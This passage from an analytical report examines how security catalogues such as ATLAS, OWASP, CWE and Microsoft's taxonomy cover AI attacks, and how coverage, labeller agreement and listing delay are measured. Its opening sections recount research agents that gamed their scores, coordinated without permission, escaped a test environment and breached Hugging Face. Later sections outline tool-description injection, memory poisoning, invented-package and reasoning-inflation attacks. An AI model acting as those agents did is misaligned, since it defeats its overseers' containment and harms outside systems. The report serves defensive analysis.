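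The records are harder to connect to the breach. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found at least three Artifactory records that credit OpenAI researchers, but neither company had confirmed that the agents used these flaws. A Dutch government advisory, NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), refers readers to OpenAI's page on the incident. OpenAI's report lists two CVE numbers, both for activity against OpenAI's systems rather than the route to Hugging Face.

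No CVE record can easily describe the research model's behaviour. OpenAI never released the model, so customers had no product to update. Also, the fault lay partly in the model's training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training sometimes rewarded these attempts. None of CWE's AI-specific weaknesses covers a developer rewarding a model for breaking its limits.

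### Whether security catalogues need an entry for the agent

Some specialists think the breach requires no new entry in security taxonomies. AI Security Ops argues that autonomous agents "don't invent new attack techniques", and OpenAI agrees that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Giving each program only the access it needs, separating systems and checking identities remain useful. OpenAI's first response on 20 July included the familiar measure of blocking all outgoing network connections from the affected research environment.

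On this view, anything new in these incidents belongs to AI safety. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four problems: agents cheated to get a higher score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents tried to deceive people, and the answers would fit poorly in a list of intrusion techniques.

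The opposing view is that defenders need a taxonomy entry for an incident whether a person or an AI agent caused it. OpenAI also supports this view, saying that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". It also warns companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 paper, goes further and discusses rogue agents that sustain themselves without an owner. It calls this possibility more speculative than people using AI as a tool, but says such agents could be very hard to detect and could pursue unpredictable aims.

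Some evidence also comes from attacks that people directed. Guru and colleagues gave an AI-run espionage campaign their maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many ATT&CK techniques as medium-risk attackers. They think ATT&CK lacks a way to record autonomous actions, such as decisions to change course during an attack. A catalogue that misses these actions in a state-directed attack will also miss them when an agent does harm without anyone's direction.

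OpenAI staff apparently took an early warning less seriously because it came from a test rather than an outsider. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed signal among the main findings of OpenAI's report.

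After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes from this that vendors must repair flaws faster. Speed helps, but these agents were still trying to get out and could find new ways to do it, so each repair protected OpenAI only until they found another flaw.

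An entry in a catalogue would not have been enough to prevent the breach, because the name of a risk category gives the person on call no instructions. OWASP had published Rogue Agents seven months earlier, and OpenAI still had no agreed way to escalate the early signs. OpenAI is now writing rules that require a response to certain behaviours, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule could have stopped the test on 27 June.

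The case for a separate entry is strongest for the company that runs the agents, because it has defences that a victim lacks. It can read an agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It can also change the agent's instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI used the instructions and software from its commercial coding product and cut the rate at which models attacked systems outside the task by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models, so this result needs outside confirmation. Hugging Face could do neither, and the existing entries on stolen credentials and hostile files cover most of the practical advice for a company in its position.

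MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) already maintains a separate knowledge base on insiders, people who misuse access that their employer gave them. Many of an insider's actions, such as compressing files, look harmless on their own, so the centre added observable facts about the person to give them context. A similar catalogue for agents could record whether an agent's task is impossible and how long it has been working. OpenAI found both informative. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

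A smaller change would be to add a field for the type of actor to each case study in ATLAS and ATT&CK, with "agent acting without human direction" as one option. MITRE could then describe the steps using existing techniques, and researchers could still find every incident of this kind. MITRE could also record what an agent did without first having to decide whether an agent can be malicious.

### Microsoft's combined taxonomy

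*Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, published by Microsoft's AI red team in April 2025, covers both security and safety failures. It defines security failures as those that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the agentic system, and safety failures as those that harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems.

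The Hugging Face breach fits several entries in Microsoft's taxonomy. The taxonomy lists insufficient isolation and excessive agency as known security failures. Its safety failures include agents that put their objective ahead of users' safety, which is close to what happened, although the people harmed were not the agents' users. An analyst can record both the weak containment and the agents' behaviour without first deciding which was the real cause.

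Microsoft's division between security and safety failures does not always match how victims have to respond. Under its definitions, the damage to OpenAI's research cluster is a security failure because the cluster was part of the system that ran the agents. The same agents' intrusion at Hugging Face would count as a safety failure because the credentials they stole belonged to someone else's system, even though Hugging Face's engineers had to treat it as a security breach. The taxonomy is also separate from the public vulnerability record. A CVE record has a field for a CWE number but none for a Microsoft failure mode, so an analyst searching CVE for rogue agents would still find only the flaws in Artifactory.

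## How coverage and delay are measured

A catalogue's coverage is the share of known attacks or incidents that fit one of its entries:

coverage = incidents that fit some entry ÷ all incidents examined

If an analyst examines 200 incidents and finds a matching catalogue entry for 150 of them, coverage is 75%. Broad entries can inflate this figure because they fit almost anything. A catalogue with an entry called "AI security failures" would cover both EchoLeak and the Hugging Face breach without helping anyone prevent either. Readers also need to know the catalogue's resolution, which is how well its entries distinguish attacks that need different defences.

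### Two lists and 100 incidents

Suppose a company has collected 100 incidents involving its AI tools and sorted them by the defence that would have stopped each one. It then checks the incidents against two lists, one broad and one narrow. All the figures are invented.

| Attack | Incidents | Defence needed | Entry in the broad list | Entry in the narrow list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents | 40 | Restrict what the assistant may do after reading them | AI misuse | Indirect injection |
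| Customers who talk a chatbot into showing other people's records | 30 | Check permissions outside the model | AI misuse | Missing permission check |
| Malicious software published under a name that a coding model invented | 20 | Check packages before installing them | AI misuse | Invented package |
| Questions that force very long reasoning | 10 | Cap the computing time for each request | Excessive cost | None |

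The broad list covers all 100 incidents and the narrow list covers 90. One way to measure resolution is to count how many pairs of incidents that need different defences fall under different entries. There are 3,500 pairs that need different defences. The broad list separates a pair only if one of the two incidents concerns cost, so it separates 90 × 10 = 900 pairs, or 26%. The narrow list separates 40 × 30 + 40 × 20 + 30 × 20 = 2,600 pairs, or 74%, even if every pair with an unlisted incident counts as a failure. An engineer choosing defences would learn far more from the narrow list, despite its lower coverage.

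In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) sorted 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, into nine domains of his own. Every case fitted, so coverage was 100%. But 81 cases (61%) went into a single domain, Misuse, which includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unapproved use of AI tools. The defences against a faked video of a chief executive have almost nothing in common with those against a hostile email. Huwyler designed the domains for estimating financial losses, and broad groups may suit that purpose. He also defines more than fifty narrower threats, but reports incident counts only by domain.

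### Whether two people choose the same entry

A coverage figure also depends on who does the labelling. If one analyst files an incident under excessive agency and another files it under prompt injection, both will count it as covered, but the catalogue has not told them what kind of attack it was. Researchers test for this by having two people label the same incidents independently. They then usually calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

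κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the proportion of incidents on which the two people agree, and *P*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two people in the invented example use the broad list, and each puts 90 incidents under AI misuse and 10 under excessive cost. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. With the narrow list plus "fits nothing" as a fourth label, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so the same 84 agreements give a κ of 0.77.

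Kappa can also be low when labellers agree on most cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared AI judges with human labellers. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a κ of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files but −0.02 for those that exhausted computing resources. The paper attributes most scores below zero to the rarity of the violations. When nearly every case is a "no", chance agreement is close to 1, and a few disagreements about the rare "yes" cases can push κ below zero. New attack classes are rare almost by definition, so a study of them should publish the count for each label alongside κ.

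The size of the double-checked sample also matters. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 85 research papers by type of vulnerability and had a second reviewer label 15 of them. Agreement was good, at 94% (κ = 0.88), but with only 15 papers, one more disagreement would have lowered the percentage by about seven points.

Two analysts can agree on every label and still be wrong, as would have happened if both had followed MITRE's old advice to file most prompt injections under command injection.

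### ATLAS case studies against OWASP's list

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, a paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers start with an existing set of categories and look for each one in the texts. ATLAS had 42 case studies in February 2026, so 52 was probably close to the whole collection at the time. They most likely used the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, since the next one came out in August 2026.

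Their abstract calls the alignment "substantial but uneven" and gives no percentage. The three kinds of gap they identify are more informative than a single figure would be.

Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS case studies. Misinformation is a likely example, because it can occur without an attacker. Such a gap is weak evidence of how common the problem is, since it may only reflect the kind of case MITRE collects.

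Other weaknesses are specific to one modality, or type of input, such as images or sound. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes the related criticism that the OWASP list's focus on language models may limit its use for other kinds of AI. The 2026 edition widened the prompt injection entry, which narrowed this gap for language models but not for other systems such as face recognition.

OWASP's list also leaves out adversaries' preparations, such as registering a web domain or training a substitute model to practise on. This is the least worrying gap for a developer, who can't stop a stranger from registering a domain. It matters more to a security team that watches for early signs of an attack, and such a team would do better to use ATLAS. *Securing AI Systems* points out that OWASP does not aim to categorise attackers' tactics in detail.

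### Studies of advisories, incidents and imagined threats

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, used GitHub's security advisories, which are notices about flaws in open-source software packages. They searched for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools, and removed those for packages that had little to do with such models. Two of the researchers then independently labelled a random sample of 100 advisories using the 2025 OWASP list. An advisory could have several labels, or "miscellaneous" if none of the ten risks fitted. Agreement between the two researchers was 0.76 by κ and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1, a related measure that is less sensitive to rare labels.

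Supply chain was the most common risk, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Shifat and colleagues do not report how many advisories were miscellaneous, but their counts for the ten risks and the overlaps between them imply 15 to 20. The list therefore covered about 80 to 85% of this sample.

They also find no evidence of new types of implementation weakness, because most of the advisories carry familiar CWE numbers, such as those for code injection and for loading untrusted stored objects. This fits the view that AI flaws are mostly ordinary software flaws. But the numbers came from the advisories, whose writers could choose only from existing entries and would have given an unfamiliar weakness the nearest one. Counting the numbers therefore can't reveal a new type of weakness. Someone would have to diagnose each flaw again from its description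 or code.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, give the fullest account of the incident data behind OWASP's latest ranking. Both are leaders of the list, but they present the analysis as their own, not as an official OWASP document. Three language models labelled 6,639 records using the twenty candidate risks from which the final ten were chosen, plus an "out of scope" label. The consensus label was "out of scope" for 2,394 records, so the twenty candidates covered 64%. But Lambros and Wilson also say that the classifier behind the 2026 incident ranking never used "out of scope", which made its coverage 100% by design. A human reviewer checked 1,200 records and found that about 38% belonged under none of the candidates, which suggests that 64% is much nearer the truth.

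Low coverage of this sample does not necessarily mean the list is flawed. Lambros and Wilson describe the records outside its scope as harms from other kinds of AI, such as face recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. But only 342 of the labelled records came from their database of AI harms, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope records must have come from vulnerability databases. Most of these are probably ordinary software flaws that a keyword search picked up because they mention AI, but a new attack class could be among them. Lambros and Wilson have published the labels and most of the text, so outsiders could check by reading a sample.

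The labels vary greatly in quality. Of the records that the classifiers filed under prompt injection, 93% belonged there. For vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the databases that supply a model with relevant text, the figure was 13%. The reviewer overruled the three models' consensus on 553 of the 1,200 records. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that this reviewer worked alone, so κ, a measure of agreement, can't be calculated for the human labels. The paper's headline κ of 0.20 measures agreement between the voters' ranking of the risks and the ranking by incidents.

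Some researchers start from threats instead of incidents. For *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats to systems in which several agents work together. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The researchers organised the threats into 193 items and scored sixteen security frameworks against each item on a three-point scale. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and five items were not covered by any framework.

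The researchers also write that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 65.3%. That percentage may be an average score divided by the maximum of 3. If so, 65.3% is an average of 1.96, just below the score of 2 that they treat as the minimum, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33% if the lowest score is 1. The choice of threats also affects the result. The researchers instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from those in existing NIST publications, so NIST's taxonomy was bound to score badly.

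The table compares the samples.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers tested | "Fits nothing" allowed? | Agreement between human labellers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogbanufe and Agrawal | 52 ATLAS case studies | OWASP list for language model applications | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | "Substantial but uneven" |
| Huwyler | 133 incidents | His own nine domains | Not stated | None reported | 100% |
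| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories on open-source packages | OWASP's 2025 edition | Yes | κ = 0.76 | About 80–85% |
| Lambros and Wilson | 6,639 vulnerability records and incidents | Twenty candidates for OWASP's 2026 edition | By the three models, but not by the ranking classifier | None, as one person did the checking | 64% or 100% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 193 threats proposed with AI | Sixteen frameworks | Yes, as a low score | None reported | 65.3% for the best |

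These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because a GitHub advisory describes a flaw found in a real package, while a threat proposed by a model may never occur. The two figures of 100% come from a researcher testing his own categories and from a classifier that had no "none" option.

### How long four attacks took to be listed

Listing delay is the time from an attack class's first public demonstration to its first entry in a catalogue. Four attacks show how much this delay depends on what counts as an entry.

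The simplest case is hostile instructions in tool descriptions. An AI agent reads a short description of each tool before deciding which to use. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions there. Its example was a tool that would look to the user like a simple calculator for adding two numbers, but whose description included instructions for the agent to read private files and pass their contents to the tool. OWASP's list for agents covered tampered tools by December 2025. According to Vectra AI, ATLAS added "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" in February 2026. A related MITRE technique, "AI Agent Tool Poisoning", explicitly mentions altered descriptions. It was probably added after January's techniques, since its number, 110, is higher than theirs.

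That makes the delay about eight months for OWASP and ten for ATLAS. But ATLAS already had an entry for indirect prompt injection that is broad enough to include tool descriptions, so it had no delay if that entry counts as coverage.

The main difficulty in measuring the delay for poisoned agent memory is choosing the starting date. Greshake and colleagues showed in February 2023 that a planted instruction could survive in the memory of a test application and take effect in a later session. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger did the same to ChatGPT's memory feature. OWASP described memory poisoning in a guide to agent threats in February 2025 and added it to its Top 10 for agents that December. MITRE added its Memory sub-technique to ATLAS in September 2025. ATLAS's delay was 31 months if measured from the laboratory demonstration, or 16 months if measured from the attack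 on a real product.

When a coding model recommends a software package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name, and the next programmer to follow the same advice will install it. Bar Lanyado of the security company Vulcan Cyber described this attack in June 2023, after finding invented package names in ChatGPT's answers. OWASP's 2023 edition listed it as an example under Overreliance within about four months.

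ATLAS took about fifteen months but described the attack in more detail. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, published at the end of September 2024, announces two new techniques for it. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, the adversary questions a model to find names it makes up. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the adversary then creates the missing package, website or email address. MITRE notes that different models can invent the same names, so an attacker who tests one model may catch users of another. Defenders therefore may not be able to avoid the attack by switching models.

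Attackers can force extra reasoning from models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *OverThink*, from February 2025, Abhinav Kumar and colleagues planted decoy puzzles in text that a model would retrieve. The model worked through the puzzles before answering the user's question, which slowed it by a factor of up to 46 in their tests. The answers could still be correct, so a user might notice only the delay or a higher bill.

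Catalogues had covered this attack in general terms for years, so by this measure the delay was negative. *From Models to Services* (2026) matches resource abuse to OWASP's Unbounded Consumption and to two ATLAS techniques, Denial of ML Service and Cost Harvesting, both from ATLAS's early years. CWE has also long had entries for using resources without limits, and Shifat and colleagues found five advisories that combined one of these (CWE-770) with Unbounded Consumption. But a developer who reads a general entry may limit only the number of requests. Because a single request can trigger the puzzles, stopping this attack requires a cap on the reasoning for each answer. An entry also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build defences. *From Models to Services* found that none of the defences it reviewed addressed resource abuse, although OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list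 it.

| Attack | First well-known demonstration | First ATLAS technique | First OWASP mention | CWE entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in tool descriptions | April 2025 | February 2026 (new) | By December 2025, under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (new, but broader) | CWE-1427, from November 2024 (existing, partial fit) |
| Poisoned agent memory | February 2023 in a test application; May 2024 in ChatGPT | September 2025 (new) | February 2025 in a guide (new); August 2026 under Prompt Injection (widened) | CWE-1427, from November 2024 (not specific to memory) |
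| Invented package names | June 2023 | September 2024 (two new techniques) | 2023 edition, under Overreliance (example in a broader entry) | None of its own in version 4.20 |
| Inputs that force costly reasoning | February 2025 | About 2021 (existing, broad) | 2023 edition, under Model Denial of Service (existing, broad) | CWE-400 and CWE-770 (existing, broad) |

OWASP was faster than ATLAS in all three cases where ATLAS added a new technique. The comparison somewhat favors OWASP, because a sentence in a broader OWASP entry counts as a mention, while MITRE has to write a separate technique. ATLAS's past delays may also be a poor guide to future ones, since it now has monthly releases. CWE has no separate entry for any of the four, and even its general entry for prompt injection took twenty months from the first proposal.

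A taxonomy can lack a heading for an attack that people already know about. Lambros and Wilson report that persistent memory poisoning and tool interface exploitation were both candidates for OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications. Voters ranked them fourth and seventh out of twenty, but both ranked about sixteenth by incidents, and OWASP left them out of the final ten. The list for agents already covered similar attacks, which may have made the omission easier to accept.

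### Why the figures can mislead

MITRE said the techniques for invented names came from its research on case studies. Similarly, according to Zenity, the SesameOp backdoor case study inspired the technique AI Service API. Any test of ATLAS on these case studies will find that they all fit, because MITRE wrote the techniques to describe them. The AMCIS study avoids most of this problem by testing OWASP's list instead. But MITRE chose the cases, so an attack that both organisations had overlooked could not appear in the results.

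Mapping one catalogue to another has a similar limitation. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) matches OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE categories, which helps a developer move from a general risk to a particular mistake. But the mapping can't show that either catalogue is complete, because the two could match perfectly and still omit the same attack. Neither has a specific entry for subliminal learning, for example.

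Delays can be measured only for attacks that somebody has discovered and listed, which makes catalogues look faster than they are. Suppose researchers demonstrate ten attacks in one year. Three years later, MITRE has listed six of them, after an average of ten months, and has not listed the other four. That average leaves out the four slowest cases, so a fairer summary would be that 60% were listed within three years. The selection of four attacks in the table has the same bias, because they are well known partly because they were listed.

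Not every demonstrated attack should get an entry. An attack may work only on one old model, or need so much access that the attacker could steal the data directly. A catalogue that listed every such result immediately would have no delay, but it would be tedious to use. A study of delay therefore needs a rule for which attacks deserved an entry, such as requiring that a separate team reproduced the attack on a different product. The researchers should set that rule before looking at the catalogues.

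### A better test

A fairer test would test one edition of a catalogue against only the incidents reported after its publication. For example, researchers could take OWASP's August 2026 list and collect incidents until August 2027. They should choose the sources without help from the catalogue's maintainers and report results separately for each source, since CVE leaves out most jailbreaks and a database of harms leaves out most software flaws.

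Two people would then label each incident independently, without seeing the CWE number or any label from a model. If they couldn't assign a category, they would choose between two other labels. "Fits nothing" would mean that they understand the attack but the catalogue has no category for it. "Too little detail" would cover records with a one-sentence description, which might otherwise be counted as either successes or failures of the catalogue. The labellers would also record which defence would have stopped each attack, so that the researchers could calculate resolution as well as coverage.

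Shifat and colleagues came close to this design. They used advisories dated from January 2025 onwards, after OWASP had released its 2025 edition, and had two labellers and a "miscellaneous" option. But they sampled only open-source packages, which excluded hosted products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. They also don't describe the advisories labelled miscellaneous, which are the most likely to contain a new attack class.

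A test like this could estimate coverage reasonably well with a few hundred incidents. If 24 out of 300 fitted no category, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true share was between 5% and 11%. Finding a particular new class would be harder. An attack behind 1% of all incidents would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 300, but only about a 58% chance of appearing at least three times, and a single odd case is easy to dismiss. Researchers should therefore combine the incidents that fitted no category from year to year, so that they can notice attacks too rare to stand out in one year's sample.
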